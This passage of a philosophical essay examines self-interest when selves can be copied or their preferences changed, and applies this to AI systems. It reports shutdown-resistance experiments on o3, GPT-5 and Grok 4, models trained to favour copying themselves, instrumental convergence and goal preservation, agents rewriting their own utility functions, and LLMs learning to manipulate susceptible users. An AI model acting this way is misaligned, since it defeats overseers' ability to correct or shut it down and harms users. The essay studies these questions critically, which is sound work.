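Now he should pay no more than half a dollar.

Armstrong denied that either of these is the true selfish answer. When people say they care about themselves, they usually mean that they value the happiness of a single line of future selves, each much like the last. This describes what they want in ordinary life, but not in worlds with copies. Both versions of Jack extend the ordinary attitude consistently to those worlds, and they differ only there. Armstrong therefore proposed writing down a complete utility function instead of asking who is really me. He added that valuing all copies equally will avoid the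 rivalry between Left and Right, as will updateless reasoning or a binding commitment.

As one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, this still leaves open whether I should add or average the welfare of two beings who are both me. Suppose I can continue as one person with a welfare of 10 or as two with a welfare of 6 each. Copying is better for me if I add, because the total is 12 rather than 10, but worse if I average, because the average is 6 rather than 10.

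I find Armstrong's argument convincing, but it helps the egoist less than he might hope, because it shows that many different selfish goals are coherent. One of them belongs to someone who counts himself as a new person at every moment and cares about none of the later ones. He would soon die, for example by walking off a cliff, but by his own standards he would have lost nothing. Armstrong thinks we don't have this goal because of evolution, since genes do better in bodies that look after their own future. This explains why we care about our later selves, but it doesn't show that we are right to.

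### Weights, conversations and characters

Companies run the same language model on many machines for thousands of users at once. Whether such systems have interests at all is controversial, but if they do, somebody has to say what has them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the main candidates:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the architecture and the trained weights define | It does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts |
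| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | One conversation may move between data centres, and one machine may handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | A company may switch models halfway through |
| Thread | The series of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another | It may be spread over several different models |

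The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the thread. Jonathan Birch rejects all four, because he thinks little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on stored results of its earlier processing. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicting what follows the 101st token (a word or part of a word) involves 64,000 links to earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the virtual instance of the four, though they also take seriously two views that identify the mind partly by its persona, the character the model adopts.

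The links are a good reason to think that a conversation is more unified than Birch allows. But they don't solve Clara's problem, because a user can continue the same conversation in two different ways, and both branches then have the same links to what came before. Identifying the agent by its character is also difficult. Researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that control traits such as flattery, but *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that finding them doesn't show where one mind ends and another begins. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, asks whether a copy of the weights would still be the same person after a little extra training, and suspects there may be no determinate answer.

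What a self-interested system would do depends on what it counts as itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that if a model's weights leaked from a laboratory, it is far from clear that the agent would have escaped. An agent that identified with its weights might welcome the leak, while one that cared only about its current conversation would gain nothing from it. The paper also discusses Palisade Research tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". *How to Count AIs* concludes that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This conclusion seems premature, since a model might respond to a change of wording for many reasons.

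*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports more direct evidence. The researchers trained models on texts that defined what "I" refers to and when it ends, but expressed no preferences and did not mention whether more copies would be better. They then asked the models whether to approve an extra copy that would not help with the task. Before this training, models approved a copy of their own deployment 15 per cent of the time and never approved a copy of an unrelated one. Models that learned to identify with something that can exist in many places, such as their weights, came to favour copying themselves and to treat any single instance as dispensable. Models that learned to identify with a single running instance did not develop this preference for their own copies. Approving a copy in a test is weak evidence of having interests, but the experiment shows that a definition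 of "I" can change what a system favours even when the training texts do not mention what is good for it.

### Choosing the rule

An egoist can't settle which definition of "me" to use by asking which would serve her interests best, because the answer depends on the definition she starts with. In the example of the £200, each definition comes out best if she already assumes it. If both successors count as her, she does best by caring about both, which gives her 20 rather than 14.1. If only Left counts, she does best by caring about Left alone, which gives her 14.1 rather than 10.

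Self-interest can still be a coherent, definite goal once an agent has stipulated who counts as itself and how to combine the welfare of several selves. For most humans the stipulation hardly matters, because each has one body and one life, so the rival definitions nearly always agree. But for an agent that other people can copy at will, "my own interests" doesn't specify whose interests count. If the agent defines them as the interests of whoever is doing the thinking, it will have reason to replace that goal before anyone copies it.

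Altruists face part of this problem too. Someone who cares about everyone equally still has to decide whether two identical copies of a person enjoying the same afternoon count once or twice, but she doesn't have to know which of them is her.

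## Interests that the choice itself will form

Kant thought happiness was too vague a notion to aim at reliably. Although everyone wants to be happy, nobody can say clearly and consistently what that would involve. Someone who wishes for riches may get envy and anxiety along with them, and someone who wishes for a long life may be miserable throughout it. A person would have to be omniscient to know what would make them happy. Kant concluded that prudence can offer only general advice, such as to be thrifty and polite, which works out well on average.

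Kant's examples are about ignorance. If someone showed the man his whole future with riches and without them, he would know whether to pursue them. But Korsgaard points out that Kant also defined happiness as the satisfaction of all of a person's inclinations, and this definition raises a problem that foresight does not solve. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he led. He could know this, along with every other fact about both lives, and still not know which is better for him. If his good depends on what he wants, he has to decide whether to go by what he wants now or by what he would want in one of the two lives, and his choice of life determines which wants he will have.

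Hedonists can treat all of this as ignorance. If only pleasure is good, one of the two lives probably contains more of it, and the philosopher just has to predict which. The problem is more serious for desire theories. Bykvist notes that it also affects theories on which a good life combines worthwhile activities with the person's endorsement, if those theories use preferences to break ties between equally worthwhile lives.

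### How choices change what people want

In Aesop's fable, a fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called this adaptive preference formation. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, because the fox doesn't choose to change his mind and doesn't notice why he has. An egoist who identifies his good with getting what he wants should apparently welcome the change, since a fox who no longer wants the grapes has one fewer frustrated desire. But it seems odd that the fox's interests should depend on whether he can reach the grapes.

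A choice can also make a person prefer the option she rejected. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) describes someone who would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single.

Some choices change people in ways they can't picture beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguished experiences that teach us what something is like, such as tasting a durian for the first time, from experiences that change what we care about. Becoming a parent usually does both. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he explains that he would currently dislike having less time for his friends, but that he has watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. He can't settle the matter by asking them,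 because they judge parenthood by values they acquired from becoming parents.

Paul suggested that people in this position could ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. This gives them a basis for choosing, but curiosity about a life is a poor measure of how well it would go.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value. A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although it currently bores her. She can't fully explain what is good about it, because only someone who already loves it could. Callard thinks the student is still acting for a reason, which she grasps only partly and expects to understand better later. A pure egoist would find this hard to imitate. He would take the class for his own benefit, not for the sake of the music as the student does, and to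 estimate that benefit he would have to rely on a taste he doesn't have.

### The young nobleman

People sometimes foresee and dread a change in their values. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse that consent even if he later asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who is asking as somebody else.

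Pettigrew gives a milder example. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision if he opts in. He now wants to opt in, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

Brink described cases of this kind as conflicts between prudence and authenticity. Prudence requires the nobleman to take account of his whole life, including the years he may spend as a contented landowner. Authenticity requires him to act on his present ideals, and being willing to split the estate with his conservative older self would cast doubt on his commitment to socialism. Brink thought that what the nobleman should do depends partly on whether the ideals are worth having. He has little reason to serve corrupt values now just because he will one day hold them. But if he is going to become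 wiser, loyalty to his present ideals isn't worth much.

This is sensible, but it requires a standard that doesn't come from either man's desires. An egoist with an objective list of goods might have such a standard, but one who thinks his good consists in getting what he wants does not.

### Weighing present against later wants

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. She now values conformity only a little more than directing her own work, so the conservation job would suit her better. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and in the police she would probably come to value conformity much more.

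Suppose that each job would change her to some extent, and that she and her possible later selves would rate the jobs as follows:

| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 5 | 6 |
| Aneri after taking that job | 9 | 8 |

Let w be the weight on her present ratings, between 0 and 1, and let the rest go to the later self that each job would produce. The two options are then worth

Police: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

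Conservation: 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

If w is below 0.5, the police job is better. At 0.2, for example, it scores 8.2 against 7.6 for conservation. If w is above 0.5, conservation is better, and at 0.8 it scores 6.4 against 5.8. At 0.5, both score 7.

Aneri's present desires favour the conservation job, but that doesn't determine how much they should count against the desires she will have later. Her later desires don't determine this either, because they would differ between the two jobs. She might have an opinion about w itself, but if she now favours 0.8 and would favour 0.2 as a police officer, she needs another weight to settle the disagreement. Neutrality between times does not remove the difficulty, because a rule that weights every year of her life equally still leaves open which years she will live.

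The example also assumes that all three Aneris use the same scale. Economists can measure one person's preferences by offering her gambles, but this leaves them free to choose the zero and the unit. If we move the police officer's zero so that her 9 becomes a 7, conservation comes out one point ahead whatever w is, although nobody's preferences have changed. Bykvist replies that we compare the strength of different people's attitudes all the time, as when we say Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly a person prefers her life to something she is indifferent to. This fixes the zero, but comparing the strength of one self's preference with another's still takes some judgement.

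### Pettigrew's weights

Pettigrew proposes that Aneri should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves, combined with her present beliefs about what will happen. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. He argues for averaging geometrically, representing each self's utilities as a point in space. If a compromise is not a weighted average of those points, some weighted average is closer to every one of them, so the compromise departs from each self's values more than it needs to.

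This argument supports averaging, but it doesn't determine the weights. In a University of Bristol project summary, Pettigrew compares the task to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. A scientist with a better record can reasonably get more weight, because all the scientists are estimating the same quantity. Aneri's selves are not estimating anything, since on Pettigrew's view a value is not a guess about a fact that one self might get right and another wrong.

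He therefore looks for guidance in cases involving different people. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her poetry and mathematics, and wanted her to go to university, though she never said so. After her grandmother's death, Roshni is leaning slightly against going. Most people would not think it a mistake if her grandmother's wishes tipped the balance. Pettigrew says the same about Blandine, who gave up time with her friends for years to prepare to be a musician, then lost interest in music and took up physics. When old friends ask her to join a band, she may give some weight to what her earlier selves wanted, because their sacrifices helped her get a university place.

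One might object that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a group of selves, the young musician did not abandon anything either. She still held her values when she ceased to exist, as the grandmother did.

This reply creates a problem for the egoist. He can defend saving for old age while ignoring other people's good on the grounds that the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. That defense is much weaker if Blandine's relation to her younger self is like Roshni's relation to her grandmother. Also, Roshni's reason is gratitude, or something like it. An egoist who set his weights by what he owed his past selves would be following a principle of fairness, and he would have to explain why it applied only to people who had shared his body.

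### Judging each life by the person who leads it

Bykvist thinks it is a mistake to look for one point of view from which to judge every possible life. Suppose that Ingrid can stay in her village or move to the city, and that her choice will affect her temperament. The numbers show how much she would favour each life, with 0 for indifference:

| | Attitude to village life | Attitude to city life |
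|---|---|---|
| If she stays | 0 | −2 |
| If she moves | 8 | 6 |

Two natural principles conflict here. The first is that a life is good for Ingrid if and only if she would favour it while leading it. By this principle the city life is good and the village life is not, so the village life can't be better. The second is that if she would prefer one life whichever she led, that life is better for her. Ingrid would prefer the village life both if she led it (0 against −2) and if she led the city life (8 against 6), so by this principle the village life is better.

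Bykvist rejects the second principle. He shows that it can also produce a circle among three lives, each better than the next and the last better than the first, even when the person's preferences within each life are consistent. He thinks we should instead compare how much Ingrid would favour village life if she led it with how much she would favour city life if she led that. The figures are 0 for the village and 6 for the city, so on his view the city is better for her.

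Ingrid would regret leaving the village, since she would give village life an 8. Bykvist answers that she would give her city life as a whole, regret included, a 6, so counting the regret separately would count it twice.

In Aneri's case, Bykvist's rule compares 9 with 8 and recommends the police, as does setting w to zero. But Bykvist doesn't reach this answer by showing that Aneri's present ratings deserve no weight. His model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any given life, and he says that it does not deal with conflicts between attitudes at different times. The nobleman has such a conflict, since he is a socialist when young and a landowner when old.

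The rule may also be too kind to people who are easily pleased. If a pill would make Ingrid adore whatever happened to her, taking it would give her a very high score. Bykvist assumes that theorists have already excluded attitudes that are irrational or not the person's own, which would probably disqualify the pill. But then Ingrid needs a test for which changes of attitude are legitimate, and her attitudes alone do not provide one. (Appealing to what she would want under ideal conditions might help, but Bykvist doubts that her possible selves would all want the same things even then.)

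### Predicting one's own changes

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, reports a series of studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. The researchers asked some people how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and asked others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life. People of all ages expected to change less than those ten years older remembered changing.

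In a smaller study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. On average, they would pay $129 to see their current favourite musicians in ten years, but only $80 for a concert today by the musicians they liked best ten years ago, so they were apparently willing to pay extra for a taste they might well lose.

Critics have questioned whether these results show an illusion. Suppose you rate yourself 4 out of 7 for sociability and think you are equally likely to be a 3 or a 5 in ten years. Your best single guess is still 4. The researchers would record a prediction of no change, although you are certain you will change by a point. This could explain much of the gap in the personality results.

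People may also exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this against a survey that had measured the same adults' personalities twice, about ten years apart, and found that the changes people remembered were about as large as the measured ones. That is good evidence that people don't exaggerate changes in their personality, but it does not directly show that they remember their old tastes and values accurately. The concert prices are even harder to interpret, since a band that was exciting ten years ago may now be past its best.

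The studies make it plausible that many people underestimate how much they will change, though probably by less than it first appears. A self-interested agent therefore has a reason to keep its options open when it can. Even if it could predict its later tastes perfectly, it would still need a value for w.

### When a system can change the wants it serves

Designers of AI systems face a version of this problem whenever a system can influence the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that acts in a series of steps. A reward function scores each action based on the user's state of mind at the time, which the assistant's actions can alter.

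In the researchers' main example, an assistant can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the assistant maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, the gains outweigh the initial loss by the third step, so over any longer period it will convert him. The researchers argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks have roughly this objective.

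Using Bob's original ratings throughout would protect him. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever recovered. Relying on original wants can even make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

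They compare eight objectives in all. Five of them differ mainly in whose evaluation counts:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system may change users so that they are easier to please |
| The user's at the start | The system may lock in early preferences, or lead users into lives they come to hate |
| The user's at the end | Almost any manipulation is acceptable if the user finally approves |
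| The one the user would have had without the system | The system cannot help users improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| Every one the user could come to have | Often the system may do nothing at all |

The other three forbid the system to influence preferences at all, make it look only one step ahead, or pick one set of preferences as correct. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be of much use.

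They also observe that changing the story can change our verdict even if the numbers stay the same. For instance, if the −100 and +100 described a man whom the assistant coaxed into learning to swim, most people would approve of the influence. The numbers measure what Bob wants before and after, but not why it is bad to be talked into conspiracy theories.

Later work has shown that systems can learn this kind of influence in practice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that some language models trained on the approval of simulated users learned to manipulate the most susceptible users, even when these made up only 2 per cent of the total, and behaved well with everyone else. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said that a new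 training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In both cases the systems learned to win approval, which is less than changing a person's deeper values, but the cases show that the incentive to influence people exists.

A purely self-interested agent is in the position of both the assistant and Bob, since it chooses the actions and has the wants that those actions change. It could raise its own score as the assistant raised Bob's, by making itself easier to please. If its good consists in satisfied desires, it has to explain why this would not benefit it.

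### A standing wish to respect later wants

A defender of the immediate will could reply that Aneri's present desires can include a wish to respect whatever she wants later. She would then need to consider only her present desires, because that wish would already cover her later ones. Humeans explain prudence in much the same way, and the explanation works for everyday purposes.

But Aneri will have later wants whichever job she takes, and a wish to respect them does not determine which set she should bring about. She could make the wish more specific. If she wants her later self to be as satisfied as possible, she should join the police, where her later rating would be 9 rather than 8. If she wants to give her present and later ratings equal weight, the two jobs tie. In each case, she has chosen w as part of the wish.

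An agent could do this and would then have a definite goal, but the wish can't show that the chosen weight is in the agent's interest. The nobleman also has a definite present will, and it gives his later wants no weight. If his interests concern his whole existence, his opinion at twenty-five about how much the rest of it should count has no special authority. If he says instead that his interests are whatever his present will implies, he has given up self-interest as a goal distinct from his present aims and adopted a version of the Present-aim Theory.

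Wishing to respect all of one's later wants would also go too far. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that changes in what people want can be short-lived or caused by outside forces. Someone who expects to want another bet at midnight may sensibly leave his bank card at home. Later approval is not a reliable test either. Pettigrew discusses a concern, raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that people may approve of a nudge only because the choice it steered them towards changed their values. We also want many things for our future whether or not we will still want them then. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy.

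Aneri could respect only the later wants she would acquire in a way she approves of. Pettigrew's discussion of two deathbed conversions suggests how this might work. Bill, a proud atheist all his life, calls for a priest because he is terrified of dying. Brenda, also an atheist, is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a visit to the Vatican that she comes to believe in God, and she is fatally injured on her way home. Pettigrew thinks Brenda has really changed, so it is fine for her to send for a priest, but that Bill still has his old values and fear is preventing him from acting on them. On this account, what a person wants at the moment can fail to express even her present values, let alone her future ones.

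The restricted wish is most convincing when the agent already endorses the direction of the change. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to be slightly more frivolous, so he has a good reason to spend time with a friend whose balance he admires. The nobleman has no such wish to become a landowner and would probably see any process that made him one as corrupting, though his older self might see it as growing up. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly include preferences about how one's preferences change, and suggest that adding them might capture more of what makes influence legitimate. But these preferences can change too. Even if Aneri now wants to respect her later wants, she may one day stop wanting to, and she would then have to decide whether to hold herself to her earlier wish.

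## Whether a rational agent must keep its present aims

Aneri might wish today to respect her later wants, and then stop wishing to. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a rational agent would protect the goals it now cares about from such changes, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps pursuing them. If they are right, an egoist has a reason to remain an egoist, but an altruist has the same kind of reason to remain an altruist.

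### Survival and resources

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and guard their goals, almost whatever those goals were. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.

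Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a felt urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans. An AI system might likewise protect its power supply because it needs power to pursue its other goals, without feeling any urge to do so.

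In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a simple model to work out the argument about resources. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that an agent cares about what happens in some of them but not in others. Extra resources never reduce the agent's options, so it loses nothing by collecting them from a region it doesn't care about, provided it gets back at least as much as it uses. Solar panels meet this condition if they produce more energy than it takes to make them. The agent gains if its best plan for the regions it cares about needs that energy. In this model, it trades with others only as long as trade brings it more than it could get by force or other means. An agent that wanted only to count the sand on one island might therefore cover the next island with solar panels, and an onlooker could easily mistake this for greed.

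### What self-protection is evidence of

Behaviour that looks self-interested is therefore almost no evidence that self-interest is an agent's terminal objective. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose that an egoist would resist being shut down in 95 out of 100 situations, and a machine that wants only to make paperclips would resist in 94. Seeing a machine resist would then be hardly any reason to conclude that it is the egoist rather than the paperclip maker.

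The paperclip machine might even resist being shut down more strongly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem, proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, about agents that can affect whether someone presses their off switch. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and will press the switch itself if it prefers the outcome of being off.

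Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance of pressing an agent's off switch if the agent does nothing, and a 10 per cent chance if it interferes. A machine that would make 6 million paperclips if it stayed on, and none otherwise, can raise the expected number from 3 million to 5.4 million by interfering. An egoist whose remaining life would be miserable, with a welfare of −6 where being off counts as 0, would lower its expected welfare from −3 to −5.4 by interfering. It would rather press the switch itself. The paperclip machine would keep working through any amount of misery, because misery doesn't reduce the number of paperclips.

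To find out whether an agent is self-interested, we need cases, such as replacement, in which its survival doesn't serve its other possible goals. An agent that wants a task done should step aside for a successor that would do it better, while an egoist should do so only if it regards the successor as itself or expects to gain in some other way.

Thorstad describes experiments that come close to this test. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems, and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. The researchers had told the models to complete a task, which shutdown would interrupt, so what looks like self-preservation may have been an attempt to finish the task. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2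 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4.

A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down. They also stopped when the team explained that the shutdown was happening because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That explanation should have given an agent that cared about its own survival more reason to resist. The models may simply have responded to clearer instructions, and a few maths exercises can't show what they would do if more were at stake. But the results are more consistent with systems trying to follow instructions than with systems trying to stay alive.

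An agent could also want to stay on and still be willing to shut down. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the switch, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but a request changes what he prefers to do.

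### How strong the tendency is

The usefulness of survival is also easy to exaggerate. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats a means as convergent, roughly, if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. If shutting down leads to outcome A, and staying on lets the agent choose between B and C, then an agent with random goals has a two-thirds chance of wanting to stay on, because each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. If staying on could lead only to B, the chances would be even. On this view, survival is useful because it gives the agent choices, and random goals provide no general reason to prefer survival without choices.

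Tarsney counts survival as a kind of power, since an agent must be alive to have any power to pursue its goals. He concludes there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. But we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know what it wants, so the claim may not help us predict what it will do. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

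In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow also considers agents with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds that such desires bias agents towards choices that leave more choices open later and towards preserving the desires themselves, but guarantee neither. His result therefore supports a weak version of goal preservation, which says that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, the agent is somewhat more likely to protect them than not.

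Bostrom's definition of a convergent means, as one that raises the chances of achieving a goal, also fits some goals better than others. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. We can ask what would raise someone's chances of catching a train, because they either catch it or miss it, but welfare comes in degrees. Suppose an operation would save an egoist's life, with a 60 per cent chance of good years worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of painful years worth −20. Without it he dies and gets 0. The operation is his only chance of more good years, but its expected value is 6 − 8 = −2, so he should refuse it.

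An agent might not use a means that would clearly help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In his paper on shutdown, he applies the same point to survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. For example, an AI system that wanted to cure diseases and also to respect people's wishes might let them switch it off.

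This is a good objection to predictions about AI systems in general, but it is weakest against the pure egoist, who has no goal except his own interests. He would stay out of the bank only if robbing it would be bad for him. If we know that an agent is purely self-interested, we can be fairly confident that it will seek resources when they are easy and safe to get. But we can't infer that an agent is purely self-interested because it seeks resources, since it might want them for almost anything.

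### Protecting the goal

The argument for goal preservation resembles the argument for survival. An agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to work towards them in the future, so Bostrom concludes that it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its subgoals as it learns more. In Tarsney's example, a powerful agent goes from wanting as many paperclips as possible to wanting as few as possible. The change would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so the agent should try to prevent it while it still wants more of them.

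Bostrom thinks that for software, the reason to preserve its goals is in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive. A program that can copy itself does not need any particular copy to survive, provided that something with the same goal continues its work. But an egoist who is about to die does not achieve his goal by being replaced with another egoist, because the replacement will look after different interests.

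Agents also sometimes have a reason to change their final goals. Bostrom describes four such cases. An agent might make itself value keeping its commitments, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. Other agents might care what it wants and reward or punish it accordingly. The agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Finally, part of its utility function might matter so rarely that it isn't worth the space needed to store it.

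*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) adds the case of a machine that wants only paperclips and is captured by a more powerful machine, which orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the captured machine has a reason to obey. It would still judge the change by the number of paperclips, as Bostrom's agents judge each change by the goals they already have.

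### Two ways to judge a future self

Not every agent would judge a change in this way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that an agent's willingness to change its goals depends on which standard it uses to evaluate the future. Let sₜ be the state of the agent's life in year t. Let V₀ be the standard by which it judges its life now, and Vₜ the standard it will have in year t. One possible rule is to maximise the expected total by the present standard:

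E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]

Another is to maximise the expected total by whatever standard the agent will have at the time:

E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

These are equivalent as long as the standard stays the same. But suppose that Mira, a novelist, can take a pill that would make her want exactly what she already has. If she refuses it, her standard won't change, and each of the next ten years will score 6. If she takes it, she will stop writing and sit contentedly in her flat, and each year will score 1 by her present standard and 10 by her new one.

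| | Refuse the pill | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Total by her present standard | 60 | 10 |
| Total by the standard she will have each year | 60 | 100 |

Mira should refuse the pill under the present-standard rule, by 60 to 10, but take it under the later-standard rule, by 100 to 60.

Everitt and colleagues describe an artificial agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its own utility function, giving every situation the highest possible score. The researchers call an agent that uses the later-standard rule "hedonistic", though it wants high scores and may feel no pleasure. They proved that if such an agent can modify itself freely, it can do no better than to give everything the top score. In their model, scores run from 0 to 1 and later scores count for less. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as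 the one before, a perfect score at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any policy can achieve.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "realistic" if it uses its present standard and also predicts how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour. Suppose a bug lets a chess-playing agent change itself so that it no longer has any reason to make good moves. A realistic agent foresees that it would then win fewer games, so it does not use the bug. They proved that if a realistic agent begins with the best policy by its original standard, it will make only changes that leave it acting equally well by that standard. It might rewrite its code to run faster, for example, but it would not give up chess.

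An agent that judges futures by its present standard can still lose its goals if it doesn't foresee how it would act without them. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "ignorant". An ignorant Mira would expect to go on writing novels after taking the pill, so she would score both futures at 60 and have no reason to avoid the pill.

These results apply to ideally rational agents. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option of self-modification, which is harmless to a perfectly rational agent, can harm one with limited rationality. The results also don't prevent an agent from tampering with its information. A realistic chess player that wants a high reward might leave its goal unchanged and alter the chess program to reward it for games it hasn't won, much as the soldier with the devil's offer could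 settle for hearing good news.

Protecting one's goals is not always good either. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If the designers had made its utility function change as it learned more about what they valued, it would want to stop learning. The young Russian nobleman who tied up his estates also judged his future by his present ideals, and he was protecting those ideals even if they were mistaken.

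### Which rule self-interest names

"My own interests" could refer to what I now consider a good life for me, or to my getting whatever I want at each time. In Pettigrew's terms, Mira has to choose w, the weight on her present ratings. The present-standard rule sets w to 1 and the later-standard rule sets it to 0. Refusing the pill is worth 60 whatever w is, because her standard stays the same. Taking it is worth

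10w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 90w

This is more than 60 if w is less than 4/9 (about 0.44). She can't tell from the phrase "my own interests" whether w should be higher or lower than that.

Self-interest concerns the agent's whole life, which seems to favour the later standard. If Mira's good consists in getting what she wants, and every year's wants count equally, then ten years of complete satisfaction should outweigh her present wish to write more novels. If she refused the pill only because the thought of that life appals her now, she would be following the Present-aim Theory, not the Self-interest Theory.

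Most people would nevertheless think that the pill was bad for Mira, because it would make her satisfied with too little. An egoist whose list of objective goods includes achievement can agree, while a hedonist would consider only which life would be more pleasant. Like the present-standard rule, both theories apply one fixed standard to her whole life. But that standard has authority because the theory is correct, not because Mira accepts it now.

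An egoist who identifies his good with satisfied desires could also adopt a fixed standard, "that I get whatever I want at the time". The two rules would then agree, because the contented life scores 10 a year by this standard even before he takes the pill. He could take it and keep his ultimate goal, as long as the pill changed only his particular wants. Goal preservation would therefore give him a reason to keep the standard but protect very little else he now cares about. He could give up his friends, his work and all his tastes if other desires were easier to satisfy.

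Everitt and colleagues worry that, in the worst case, an agent that has given itself a perfect score will care only about surviving to keep it, though they think it might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down. An egoist who wanted only to get whatever he wanted might likewise end up protecting a life that contained nothing he now values.

### The timing problem

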